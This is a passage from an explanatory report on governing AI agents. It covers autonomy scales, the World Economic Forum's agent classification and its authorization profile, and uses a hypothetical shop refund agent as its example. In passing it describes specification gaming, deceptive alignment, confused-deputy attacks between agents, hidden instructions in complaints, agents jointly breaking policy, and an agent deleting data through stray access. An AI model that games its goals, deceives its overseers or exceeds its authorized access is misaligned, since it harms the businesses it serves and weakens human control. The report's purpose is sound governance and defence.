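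An agent's level of autonomy is also a poor measure of the damage it can do. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can use only a calculator. For this reason, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses two scales, one for who reviews and controls the agent's work and one for its operational reach. It treats reversibility as a property of the action. For example, an employee's approval makes a bank transfer less likely to be wrong but doesn't make it easier to undo.

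Suppose the shop had to choose between two versions of its agent. The first can pay up to 5,000 euros per claim, but an employee must approve every payment. The second pays without approval or supervision, but the payment system stops it once its refunds reach 500 euros in a day. The second version would rank as more autonomous on all three scales, but it can cost the shop at most 500 euros a day, while one careless approval of a payment by the first version can cost up to 5,000 euros.

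The low rating is safer only if the employee pays attention, and the scales don't measure how well people supervise agents in practice. SAE bases a person's "role" on what the design expects of them, so a driver who ignores the road still counts as the driver. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of L4.

Autonomy still matters despite these problems. If two agents had the same tools and limits, the shop would have good reason to watch the more autonomous one more closely. But autonomy works better as one factor among several than as the basis for a whole law. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, for example, borrows the five user roles as part of a wider risk assessment. The World Economic Forum, which also draws on the driving levels, combines autonomy with other properties.

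### Who would measure autonomy, and how

Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which gives arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The issuer would run its own private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for changes.

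Each certificate would apply to a particular combination of model, tools and environment. If the software company gave the refund agent a tool for booking couriers, it would have to renew the certificate, though a small change might need only a quick review. Renewal is a sensible precaution, but it could be expensive for products that change every few weeks. The shop's customers would also learn less from the certificate than they might expect, because one L4 refund agent could have a payment limit of 100 euros and another a limit of 5,000.

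Feng and colleagues suggest testing an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. If it fails, a person begins by approving or rejecting its actions, as at L4, and becomes more involved in each round until the agent succeeds.

For example, an evaluator could give the refund agent 500 old claims and require 98% correct decisions. If the agent got 475 (95%) right on its own, it would fail the first round. If it got 495 (99%) right with an employee able to reject payments, it would pass the second and receive an L4 rating.

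This test measures how much help an agent needs, whereas Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how much involvement the designers intended. An agent that pays bad claims without asking anyone would need a lot of help to reach 98%, so it could receive a low autonomy rating, even though it is dangerous because it acts alone when it shouldn't. An evaluator would also need to record what the agent does when help is available and it doesn't ask.

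Other methods also have gaps. Inspecting an agent's code takes few resources and can show which calls require approval, but as Feng and colleagues note, it doesn't capture how the agent and its user interact. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and product demonstrations, without experimental testing. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments on the findings. Developers' records of real use could fill some of these gaps. Interface considers realistic tests of autonomy an open research problem, partly because the results depend on an agent's tools and how people work with it.

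No single organization has all the information needed for a rating. The software company knows how it designed the refund agent to ask for approval, and an outside evaluator could check the company's account. Only the shop knows what payment limit it has set and whether anyone is watching the screen. ExxonMobil's reviewers can examine both the system and its surroundings because they work for the company that uses it, but that company also gains if they approve more autonomy. An internal review is probably enough for a shop's refund agent, since the shop pays for most of the agent's mistakes. If an agent's errors would mainly harm other people, as when it rejects job applicants, an outside body would have to inspect it both in the laboratory and where it is used.

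## The World Economic Forum's classification of agents

The World Economic Forum classifies agents by several properties instead of placing them on a single scale. The Forum is best known for its annual meeting in Davos, but it also publishes guidance on technology. According to its *Our Institutional Framework*, it began in 1971 as a not-for-profit foundation, and in 2015 the Swiss authorities gave it the status of an international organization for public-private cooperation. It can't make rules for companies, so its papers aren't binding. Each paper on agents carries a disclaimer that its conclusions don't necessarily represent the views of the Forum or all its members.

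The series has three papers: a primer from December 2024, a paper on classification and governance from November 2025, and a May 2026 guide to authorizing each deployment. It is mainly for organizations that adopt agents, though the primer also addresses policymakers. The World Economic Forum wrote all three with Capgemini, a consultancy that earns money by helping companies adopt technology. The 2025 paper opens with the finding that 82% of organizations plan to use agents within one to three years, and cites Capgemini's own 2024 survey for it in an endnote. The working group behind the paper had a wider range of views. Its members came mostly from companies and universities, and the acknowledgments include Margaret Mitchell, who argues that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

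### The 2024 primer

The World Economic Forum's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2024) sorts agents by how they choose an action. Its four types come from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

| Type | How it chooses an action | Example in the primer | Equivalent at the online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Applies a fixed rule to the current input | Keyword spam filter | The program that refunds returned parcels |
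| Model-based reflex | Applies rules, but also uses stored information | Smart thermostat | The same program, if it also checked for earlier refunds |
| Goal-based | Plans steps toward a goal | Chess program | The refund agent |
| Utility-based | Scores possible outcomes to balance conflicting aims | Self-driving system | An agent that weighs the cost of a refund against the risk of losing the customer |

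This use of "agent" is very broad. It includes the parcel program, which the Forum's 2026 guide would class as automation. A system's type is also a poor guide to how much damage it can do. A reflex program with access to the shop's bank account could lose more money than a utility-based agent that only makes recommendations.

The primer divides the risks of agents into technical, socioeconomic and ethical ones. Some technical failures happen because an agent can't do its job, and others because it competently pursues the wrong goal. In "specification gaming", an agent exploits a loophole in its instructions. The refund agent, for example, might close complaints quickly by paying doubtful claims. In "goal misgeneralization", an agent applies a learned goal where it doesn't fit. A refund agent trained on Christmas claims, when the shop refunded nearly everything, might still refund nearly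 everything in March. The primer also covers "deceptive alignment", in which an agent appears to have the intended goals during testing but has different internal objectives. Other risks it covers include scams, job losses, decisions that nobody can explain, and users who lack the expertise to switch off a faulty agent.

According to the primer, an agent's risk depends largely on where a company uses it. The primer describes healthcare and driving as high-stakes and customer service as low-stakes. The low-stakes label fits the refund agent while its limit is 100 euros. If the shop removed the limit, the agent could do far more harm while still working in customer service, so the sector alone is a poor guide to risk.

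For governance, the primer recommends monitoring agents' behavior with thresholds that trigger alerts, educating the public, retraining workers and setting clear ethical guidelines. It doesn't match these measures to particular types of agent, but asks technical experts, civil society and people who work on governance to agree on new mechanisms. *AI agents can empower human potential while navigating risks*, a summary by Larsen and Li, two of the Forum's staff, calls on governments, industry and international organizations to "create and enforce best practices", but doesn't say who would enforce them.

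### Why access control is not enough

The World Economic Forum's November 2025 paper, *Foundations for Evaluation and Governance*, tries to connect safeguards to the properties of each agent. It focuses mainly on agents built on language models. It mainly argues that governance designed only for access control and system reliability is no longer enough, because agents increasingly take on roles like those of human decision-makers. Agents may misuse tools, drift from their earlier behavior or pursue goals that don't match the company's.

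The two older approaches can miss an agent's mistaken decision. Suppose the refund agent pays 64 euros for a kettle that the shop has already replaced. The agent had permission to use the payment tool and the money arrived, so access control worked and the payment system was reliable. Neither check covers whether the agent should have paid.

The Forum argues for adding checks on an agent's decisions to the existing controls. Access control remains just as important, since stricter access control would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The Forum still considers it essential to follow least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

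### The comparison with a new employee

The Forum suggests governing agents more like human users, who earn permissions and trust by performing well over time, and compares adopting an agent to hiring a new employee. A company would first test the agent on cases with known answers, then have a person approve its actions, and give it more autonomy only after it had proved reliable. The shop could start by letting its agent draft refunds for an employee to send. After a good month, the agent might issue refunds of up to 20 euros by itself, and after three more good months, up to 100 euros.

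This is sensible advice, but a trial period reveals less about an agent than about a person. An employee who handled claims well last year will probably handle them well next week, but the software company could replace the agent's model over the weekend, and last year's record would then be for a different system. An agent's mistakes can also be more uniform. It could misread a clause of the refund policy in every claim, whereas ten employees are unlikely to all misread it in the same way. The World Economic Forum's 2026 guide limits the comparison with employees to the structure of onboarding, because agents have no moral responsibility or reputation to protect.

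Calling software an employee may also affect the people who check its work. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in an experiment with more than 1,200 managers, participants found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. They also placed 9 percentage points less responsibility for errors on individuals and 8 percentage points more on the AI.

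In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Krass describes the same research more cautiously. The managers, who worked in human resources and finance, had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. The researchers told one group that the documents came from an unnamed AI tool, another that they came from a human colleague called Alex, and a third that they came from an AI team member called Alex-3. Overall, most differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The large effect appeared among managers whose companies already had AI "employees". In that subgroup, those who reviewed Alex-3's work checked it 16% less intensively than those who reviewed the unnamed tool's.

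A result from one subgroup is weaker evidence than a result for all the managers, and the experiment didn't test the Forum's proposal. The Forum wants agents to earn permissions gradually, which doesn't require giving them names or places on an organization chart. However, the 2025 paper refers to organizations that "hire" agents. The shop could adopt the trial period without this language and keep a named person responsible for the refunds.

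### The seven dimensions

The Forum classifies an agent along seven dimensions. Two of them, function and use case, are short descriptions, and the other five are rated on a scale between two extremes. The paper uses a robot vacuum cleaner as its example. The table shows the Forum's ratings for the vacuum, alongside ratings for the refund agent based on the same definitions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Robot vacuum cleaner | Refund agent |
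|---|---|---|---|
| Function | The agent's task | Navigating indoors and cleaning floors | Settling refund claims |
| Role | Whether it is a specialist or a generalist | Specialist | Specialist |
| Predictability | Whether the same input always gives the same output | Deterministic, though it may take unspecified routes | Non-deterministic |
| Autonomy | How far it decides when and how to act | Medium; works alone within the mapped home | Medium to high; settles small claims alone |
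| Authority | What it has permission to do | Low; can only sense, move and vacuum | Medium; reads orders, writes to customers and pays up to 100 euros |
| Use case | The domain in which it works | Home vacuuming | Customer service at an online shop |
| Environment | How simple or complex its surroundings are | Moderate; a home with occasional moving obstacles | Fairly complex; customers may leave out facts or lie |

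The environment rating combines several conditions. In the simplest environment, an agent has complete information, its actions have predictable results and nothing changes except through those actions. Each task is also independent of the last, the agent has a limited set of possible actions, and it doesn't need to consider anyone else's behavior. The refund agent's payments have predictable results and the shop's policy rarely changes. But the agent can't inspect the kettle, and a customer whose story worked once may try it again. A reviewer could reasonably rate this environment a little above or below "fairly complex", because the paper gives no rule for weighing the conditions.

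Even the vacuum cleaner's rating varies. The 2025 paper rates its environment as moderate, but Benjamin Larsen calls it "relatively simple" in *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*. Larsen worked on the paper for the Forum, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood the method. The disagreement matters little for a vacuum cleaner, but a similar one about the refund agent could change how closely the shop supervises it.

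Autonomy is harder to rate because the Forum defines it in two ways, first as the degree to which an agent can "define and pursue objectives" and then as the capacity to decide when and how to act toward a goal. The refund agent scores low on setting objectives because the shop sets them, but much higher on deciding how to settle a claim. The Forum's example of full autonomy is a customer service agent that automates interactions, resolves queries and personalizes its answers using a company's knowledge base. The refund agent does much the same work, so it might count as fully autonomous even though an employee approves every refund above 100 euros.

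The predictability slider barely distinguishes between language-model agents, since nearly all of them can respond differently to the same input. Measuring how consistently an agent responds would be more useful. The shop could submit the same claim 100 times in a test and count the payments. An agent that paid 99 times would need less checking for consistency than one that paid 60 times, although both are non-deterministic. The shop would still have to check whether paying was the right decision.

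### From classification to governance

The Forum's method has four steps, and classification is the first:

1. Classification records what the agent is for, how it behaves and where it works.
2. Evaluation tests how well it performs under realistic conditions.
3. Risk assessment uses the profile and the test results to identify possible harms and decide whether they are acceptable.
4. Governance turns the findings into safeguards and assigns responsibility for them.

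To evaluate an agent, the provider first tests basic abilities such as planning and tool use. The agent then works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its intended surroundings, before moving to limited live use under close monitoring. Full deployment follows only once it has proved reliable. The Forum notes that adopters can test in the most realistic conditions but often lack the resources to design good tests, while existing benchmarks rarely include unclear goals or changing workflows. It therefore wants providers and adopters to develop measures together. Its example is a coding assistant, which a company would test on ambiguous or conflicting code as well as ordinary tasks. The company would also ask programmers whether they found the assistant reliable and watch for any decline after release.

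The risk assessment has five stages. The company defines the context and its criteria for acceptable risk, identifies risks, estimates their likelihood and impact, compares the results with its criteria, and then manages the risks that remain. For a self-driving car, the Forum considers how often a faulty sensor might cause the brakes to fail and how severe the injuries would be. It weights the score by the car's autonomy and authority but doesn't give the weights.

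The shop could apply these stages to wrong payments. Suppose it runs 2,000 old claims of up to 100 euros through the agent in a sandbox, and the agent wrongly pays 20 of them, or 1%. With 900 such claims a day and an average wrong payment of 40 euros, the shop would expect to lose 9 × 40 = 360 euros a day. If it had decided to accept a loss of at most 200 euros a day, the agent would fail. Requiring a photograph might halve the error rate, and the agent would then pass with an expected loss of 180 euros a day.

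The result depends on the 200-euro criterion, which the shop chose. The Forum acknowledges that defining such thresholds and applying them consistently "remains a central challenge". The calculation also includes only the shop's losses. If the photograph requirement led the agent to refuse more valid claims, the improvement would come at the customers' expense. The Forum asks companies to identify everyone an agent might harm, but it doesn't explain how to weigh a customer's loss against the company's savings.

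In the governance step, oversight increases with an agent's autonomy, authority and the complexity of its surroundings. The Forum favors a human in the loop for high-risk or less predictable settings and a human on the loop for stable, clearly defined ones. These controls can change while an agent is running. In the Forum's example of a personal assistant, software would reduce the assistant's permissions when it detected unusual behavior or a policy breach. Similarly, the shop could switch its agent from paying refunds to drafting them if claims from one postcode suddenly tripled.

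### Safeguards for every agent

The Forum wants nine kinds of safeguard for every agent, whatever its classification:

| Area | What the Forum recommends | What the shop might do |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Least privilege and clear task boundaries | Block access to payroll and supplier accounts |
| Legal compliance | A data protection impact assessment and checks against privacy law | Examine how the agent uses names, addresses and order histories |
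| Testing | Sandbox runs or controlled pilots, input and output filters, and outside audits | Run old claims with payments turned off |
| Monitoring | Logs of all actions, with alerts for anomalies | Alert the supervisor when one customer receives several refunds |
| Human oversight | An assigned oversight model and triggers for exceptions | Send claims above 100 euros to an employee |
| Identity | A unique identifier for each agent, attached to its outputs | Mark each payment with the agent's identifier |
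| Long-term management | Plans for monitoring, updates and retirement | Repeat the tests when the model changes; cancel the agent's credentials when it retires |
| Explainability | Tools to interpret its behavior, and measures of trust | Show the policy clause and order data behind each refund |
| Manual redundancy | A way to keep critical work going without the agent | Keep employees trained to process claims |

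Several of these overlap with the advice from Singapore and the cyber agencies, but companies could easily neglect the last one. If the refund agent failed, the 50 hours of daily checks would take more than six people working full-time. A shop that had cut its refund team to one employee would have a backlog within hours, even with written instructions for the work.

Some of the list seems excessive as a universal minimum. An outside audit makes sense for an agent that pays customers, but it could cost more than an agent that only suggests titles for product pages. The Forum says that the depth of safeguards should match the risk, so a small company might reasonably do only a short version of each, though the paper doesn't specify how short.

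The Forum also leaves unclear what a riskier agent needs beyond the minimum. It describes a progression from baseline safeguards to enhanced controls and then systemic risk management, but it lists concrete mechanisms only for the baseline. The rest is described in general terms, such as a move from basic logs to real-time oversight with AI. As rules of thumb, Larsen's article recommends more safeguards for agents with high authority and autonomy in complex environments, stricter monitoring for non-deterministic behavior, and no automatic trust for agents that connect to outside systems. These would help a company decide which agent to examine first, but the shop couldn't use them to determine which control to add if it raised its payment limit from 100 to 500 euros.

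### Better distinctions, but no thresholds

Rating autonomy and authority separately is a clear improvement on a single scale. An agent that can pay 5,000 euros per claim with an employee's approval has more authority but less autonomy than one that can pay only 500 euros a day without approval, and the Forum's profile would show both differences.

The separation also gives the shop more ways to reduce risk. If it can't afford a supervisor, it can keep the agent's autonomy and lower the payment limit. If it needs the agent to handle expensive products, it can raise the limit and require approval. The Forum also suggests restricting the agent's surroundings. For example, the shop could have the agent accept only claims about orders from the past 30 days.

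The sliders don't show when a difference becomes important. Authority runs from read-only access to full administrative control, and payment limits of 100 and 5,000 euros both fall somewhere between the two. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses three defined steps: reading or advising, creating or modifying content, and full authority to execute transactions. Two reviewers would be more likely to agree on these, and the refund agent's ability to pay suggests the highest step. But the steps also leave out the size of the payment, so the shop would get a more useful rating by combining them with limits in euros. ARC also rates the sensitivity of an agent's data separately, while the Forum has no dimension for it.

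The Forum recommends levels of autonomy because they help organizations set clear expectations, and it points to the levels of driving automation as a model. But it defines only the two ends of its own spectrum, a simple chatbot and the customer service agent. Zheng and colleagues define all five of their levels and expect most agents in real use to stay within the lowest three. A company could use the five-level scale within the Forum's profile, provided its suppliers used the same one.

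It is reasonable to leave thresholds open, since a 100-euro payment may be trivial for an airline and serious for a small charity, and the Forum presents its method as a conceptual approach for many industries. But the Forum also wants classification to provide a common basis for comparing agents, and sliders can't do that unless organizations agree on what the positions mean. Even a few reference points would help, such as whether an agent can send money or contact people outside the company, and whether anyone can reverse its actions.

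The examples leave other gaps. Although the paper focuses on language-model agents, two of its four worked cases are a vacuum cleaner and a self-driving car. Both are easy to understand, and the Forum intends its method to cover physical machines too. But a household vacuum cleaner doesn't handle customer complaints that might contain hidden instructions, and its limited permissions make its authority easy to rate. The coding assistant and the personal assistant are closer to the paper's subject. Each case also illustrates a different step of the method, so readers never see how one agent's profile leads to a test result, then a risk score and finally a set of controls.

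The method is hardest to apply when agents work together, because its seven dimensions describe one agent at a time. The Forum observes that most agents already contain specialized sub-agents, and it warns that connected agents may interpret the same instruction differently or that one agent's failure may spread to others. If the shop divided the refund work among three agents and classified them separately, the two that only read claims and orders would have low authority. Yet a mistake by either could lead the third to make a wrong payment. The shop would need to classify the three as a group, which is how the Forum's 2026 guide treats cooperating agents when a company authorizes them.

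## The World Economic Forum's authorization profile for each deployment

A company that has classified its agent still has to decide what to let it do. The World Economic Forum's earlier papers on agents deal mainly with what an agent is and can do. Its third, a playbook released with Capgemini on May 26, 2026, covers what a company should authorize an agent to do in a particular workflow and how the company can stay accountable for the result. The playbook recommends recording these decisions in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), which the company writes before the agent goes live and keeps up to date until it retires the agent.

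Each profile covers one deployment. If the online shop used the same software to settle refunds and to pay suppliers' invoices, it would write two profiles, because a wrong payment to a supplier could be a hundred times larger than a wrong refund. Agents that work together on one job count as a single system, so the shop would need only one profile if it split the refund work among three agents. The Forum would let employees experiment with simple agents they build themselves, but it wants a profile once such an agent connects to company systems, works across teams or does something consequential.

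Developers already describe their products in several kinds of document. A model card covers a model's training data, test results and known limitations. A system card covers an application that uses a model, along with its risks and safeguards. An agent card describes an agent's tools, memory and interfaces, and the World Economic Forum has compared it to a resume. Some agent cards are also files for other software to read. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) explains that under Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents, a company publishes its agent's card at a predictable web address so that other agents can find out what the agent does.

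None of these documents shows what a particular company has authorized. If the software company sold its refund agent to two shops, both would get the same agent card, but one might let the agent refund up to 100 euros and the other only 20. The profile incorporates the agent card and adds the company's decisions, with the names of the people who made them.

### A profile for the refund agent

The profile has seven sections. The World Economic Forum doesn't provide a completed example, so the right-hand column shows what the online shop might write.

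| Section | What it records | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose, its limits and a named owner | Settles refund claims; passes on any claim that mentions an injury; the head of customer service owns the deployment |
| B. Operating context | The workflow, users, systems, data and countries | Order database, payment tool and customer messages; names, addresses and order histories; sales in the EU |
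| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with checkpoints | Pays up to 100 euros per order; the next table gives the details |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technology that enforces section C | The payment tool rejects larger amounts unless an employee has approved them |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | The tests required for release and for wider authority | At most 10 wrong payments in 2,000 old claims |
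| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What happens in live use, and every important change | All tool calls, wrong payments, complaints and model updates |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization | Who approved the agent, and when they must decide again | The head of customer service and the finance manager; every six months, or sooner after a trigger |

Section C includes a register of consequential events, the Forum's term for outputs or actions with significant legal, financial, safety or similar effects. For each event, the register gives the reason it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, the checkpoint it must pass, the approver and the route for escalating a problem. A shortened version for the shop, with some routine and prohibited actions added, might look like this:

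| Action | Status | Can the shop undo it? | Checkpoint and approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Permitted | Nothing to undo | None; the scaffold keeps a log |
| Pay up to 100 euros on one order | Permitted | Only if the customer returns the money | The payment tool adds up earlier refunds, under a rule the finance manager approved |
| Pay more than 100 euros | Conditional | Only if the customer returns the money | An employee approves; doubtful cases go to the finance manager |
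| Refuse a claim | Conditional | Yes, if the customer complains | An employee reads the refusal first |
| Change a customer's bank details | Prohibited | Not always in time | The agent has no tool for it |

The Forum lets a checkpoint be a fixed rule in software instead of a person, which suits the shop because its staff couldn't properly review 900 small refunds a day. Automated checkpoints are also hard to avoid, because the Forum's definition of consequential effects includes customer-facing interactions. Taken literally, that covers every message the refund agent sends.

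Clear limits on an agent's authority don't ensure that it makes good decisions. In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet (2026) argues for authorization profiles using two experiments in which the startup Andon Labs put agents in charge of real businesses. Mona, which ran a café in Stockholm, ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match the menu it had designed. Luna, which ran a shop in San Francisco, struggled to set prices that fitted demand. Duet, who leads data and AI innovation at the Forum's Centre for AI Excellence, blames these problems on unclear boundaries, loosely defined objectives and insufficient oversight. A spending cap would have limited the cost of Mona's orders but wouldn't have made them match the menu, so the tests in section E matter as much as the limits in section C.

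### Three phases and their gates

The company fills in the profile in three phases. Each phase has a gate, a set of requirements that the company must meet.

1. In system design and assessment, the shop completes sections A to C, plans the controls and tests for D and E, and assigns the deployment a risk tier. Every limit in section C needs a planned technical control, and the shop may not rely solely on another AI system to verify a critical limit. The deployment owner and the person accountable for the risk then approve the draft.
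2. In the prepare and deploy phase, engineers build the controls and run the agent in a sandbox, where they simulate attacks, missing information and broken tools. At the gate, the shop has to show that the agent met its test thresholds and that staff can pause it, revoke its access and return the work to its earlier process. The owners then sign section G.
3. In the monitor and improve phase, the agent works live while staff investigate incidents and repeat the tests. The gate here is a continuing condition. The agent keeps its authorization only while the shop keeps its records current, holds its scheduled reviews and renews approval after important changes. When the agent retires, the shop revokes its credentials and gives its work to someone else.

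The second gate requires controls that nobody can bypass "in normal operation", which leaves a gap for cases such as the PocketOS deletion. A profile can cover only the access its authors know about, so a team that didn't know about the stray access token could have completed every section honestly and still approved the agent. A thorough team might have found the token in sandbox tests, which the Forum wants to include unusual conditions and security risks.

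### Wider authority and renewed approval

The Forum recommends starting with narrow permissions and widening them only at a "promotion gate", which requires new test results, stable performance in live use and fresh signatures. Suppose the shop wants to raise its agent's limit from 100 to 200 euros. A good record on small claims isn't enough, because expensive products may attract more fraud. Employees already decide the larger claims, so the shop could have the agent draft a decision on each one and compare it with the employee's.

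If 60 claims a day fell between 100 and 200 euros, the shop would have 600 comparisons after ten days. If the agent had wrongly approved none of them, the shop could be about 95% confident that the true rate of wrong approvals was below 0.5%, provided future claims resembled these. One wrong approval would raise that bound to about 0.8%, and the shop would need more cases to bring it back to 0.5%. The Forum leaves such calculations to each company. It links the amount of evidence to the risk tier but defines neither the tiers nor the thresholds.

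An agent can also lose authority. The Forum's triggers for renewed approval include incidents, drift in the agent's behavior and changes to its scope, tools or context. The shop might review its agent after adding a courier-booking tool, entering a new country or finding in a monthly check that more than 1% of payments were wrong. Test results apply only to the configuration tested, so a good record doesn't automatically carry over to a new model. This addresses one weakness in comparing agents to employees, but only if the software company tells the shop when it changes the model.

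Evidence can become irrelevant even if the agent stays the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose tests assumed ordinary markets. In a severe disruption, those test results are still genuine but no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. Similarly, a faulty batch of kettles could bring the shop hundreds of valid claims in a week, and tests on ordinary claims would be weak evidence of how well the agent could pick out the false ones.

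A review every six months would miss such a change, and even the Forum's triggers may take effect too late for payments already in progress. If an 80-euro refund was queued when the shop cut the limit to 20 euros, the payment could still go out under the old approval. Shajari's system numbers each version of an agent's authority and rejects any action approved under an outdated version. It has worked in a prototype with simulated trades, but it depends on detecting that conditions have changed.

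### Deployment contexts and shared permissions

Section B places each deployment in one of three contexts, according to whose identity checks and rules the agent can rely on.

| Context | Where agents interact | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Within one organization | The refund agent works with the shop's own systems and logins |
| Level 2 | Between organizations on one platform | The shop's buying agent deals with a seller's agent on a marketplace that checks both |
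| Level 3 | Across organizations and platforms, with no central authority | A customer's personal assistant, which another company runs, files a claim with the refund agent |

These levels don't measure autonomy. An agent that only asks a supplier's agent for a delivery date could be at Level 3, while one that runs a warehouse all night without supervision could be at Level 1. The refund agent could also move from Level 1 to Level 3 without the shop doing anything, as soon as customers started sending their own agents. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, warns that some of these agents will use the customer's ordinary browser session and may be indistinguishable from the customer. The shop might then record the wrong context in its profile without knowing it.

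When one agent calls another, the Forum limits the invoked agent to the permissions that both agents hold. Suppose the shop adds a helpdesk agent that answers general questions and can call the refund agent:

| Permission | Helpdesk agent | Refund agent | Refund agent when the helpdesk agent calls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read payment records | No | Yes | No |
| Change delivery addresses | Yes | No | No |
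| Pay refunds | Up to 20 euros | Up to 100 euros | Up to 20 euros |

The rule prevents "confused deputy" attacks between agents. An attacker who took over the helpdesk agent could not use it to obtain a 100-euro refund. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes software that could enforce a similar rule. An agent can pass on only part of its own authority, and a gateway checks each tool call just before it reaches the tool.

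The rule can also block valid claims. If the helpdesk agent had no permission to pay refunds, the refund agent couldn't pay any on its behalf. The shop might then give the helpdesk agent payment rights it doesn't otherwise need, which would conflict with least privilege. *AGENTCAP* suggests avoiding this by separating communication from delegation. The helpdesk agent could forward the customer's message, and the refund agent would treat it as a new claim under its own permissions. But an attacker who controlled the helpdesk agent could then forward invented claims of up to 100 euros, so the refund agent would have to check forwarded claims as carefully as claims from strangers.

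### The agent passport

At Level 3, the other party can't look up an agent's permissions in a shared system. The Forum suggests that agents may need an "agent passport", a portable credential with claims about the agent's identity, authorization and compliance with the law in particular countries. Other systems could verify these claims automatically. The passport would contain no personal data and would refer to official registries to establish identity. A customer's assistant could use it to confirm that the refund agent acts for the shop and may promise refunds of up to 100 euros.

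The Forum presents the authorization profile as a concept, but related tools exist. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) specifies a signed passport that lists what an agent may do. In its example, the agent can charge up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a day, and software blocks anything beyond those limits before the tool runs. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a company, Indicio, that issues credentials to agents so they can prove their authorizations elsewhere.

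No common international standard exists yet. In July 2026, the ITU announced a focus group to keep agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin, *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, 2026). Two months later, Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that it was still unclear how anyone could confirm who is behind an agent's transaction.

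Even a valid passport would prove only who made a claim. *We Have All the Cards* points out that a correctly signed agent card can still contain deceptive claims about what the agent can do, and a passport could have the same problem. According to *AI Identity*, current credentials also cannot show whether someone has manipulated an agent's reasoning. Revoking a passport would be difficult too, because a shop that lowered its limit would need every outside system to stop trusting the old passport. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal for similar credentials, treats revocation as an open design question.

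A passport also wouldn't settle a conflict between two organizations' rules. Suppose the shop's buying agent may order 2,000 euros of kettles, subject to a manager's approval within a day, while the supplier's agent treats every accepted order as final. Each agent follows its own profile, but the companies disagree about whether they have a contract. The Forum gives a similar example of a buyer agent and a vendor agent, and acknowledges that it offers no universal way to resolve such conflicts.

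The A2A standard doesn't resolve them either. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026) explains that the standard lets agents prove who they are but leaves their permissions to be set in each deployment. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) found that none of A2A's four official example extensions addresses governance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that the standard doesn't cover the legal relationship between the organizations. For now, the shop and its supplier would have to agree in an ordinary contract on when an order becomes binding.

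### When authorized agents break policy together

The Forum concedes that a system made of "perfectly certified" parts can still break an organization's policies. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden result that neither could reach alone, if the result requires something from each. For example, one of the shop's agents might have access to customers' addresses and another to the dates when those customers have asked couriers not to deliver. Each piece of information is harmless in its own workflow, but together they show which homes are likely to be empty.

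*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tested how often such problems occur when each agent knows only its own department's policy. Across eight language models, the share of risky cases in which agents broke policy ranged from 14%, for Claude Opus 4.6, to 98%. Most violations occurred when data moved from one department to another. The prompts emphasized completing the task, and the data carried no policy labels, so a company that labeled sensitive data might see fewer violations.

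The Forum's main response is to authorize cooperating agents as one system and test them in their real setting. This is a good approach within a single company, but the shop can't thoroughly test a supplier's agent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes an additional control, software that records the actions in each session and blocks forbidden combinations. The shop could let an agent read addresses or email outside companies, but not both in one session. This guarantees safety only if someone has thought of every harmful outcome and the list covers them all. The Forum's register describes actions one at a time, so the shop could add a list of forbidden combinations to its profile.

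### Adoption, self-assessment and outsiders

As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that any organization has adopted the profile. The World Economic Forum's project page, *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities*, lists the playbook but names no users. The profile has been available for only six months, and companies may be using it without announcing it. Nobody has shown that it reduces accidents or speeds up deployment, as the Forum hopes it will. Weak evidence is common in this field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the practices for managing agents' risks, and the evidence behind them, vary considerably in maturity.

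No detailed independent critique of the authorization profile has appeared. The Sociable's *Onboarding AI agents can be like onboarding new employees* (2026) objects to describing agents as though they were staff, but it doesn't examine whether the profile would work. Shajari mentions the profile only briefly, as earlier work that separates capability from authorization.

Capgemini co-wrote the playbook and, in *AI safe systems and technologies*, describes itself as a strategic partner of the Forum. It also sells a service for registering, monitoring and controlling agents. Its sales sheet for that service, *Agentic Control and Management* (2026), tells companies that their "agentic workforce needs a HR department". A consultancy that sells agent management has little reason to ask whether a simpler procedure would be enough. However, the sheet doesn't mention the profile, and the playbook's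 many contributors include academics and safety researchers as well as technology companies.

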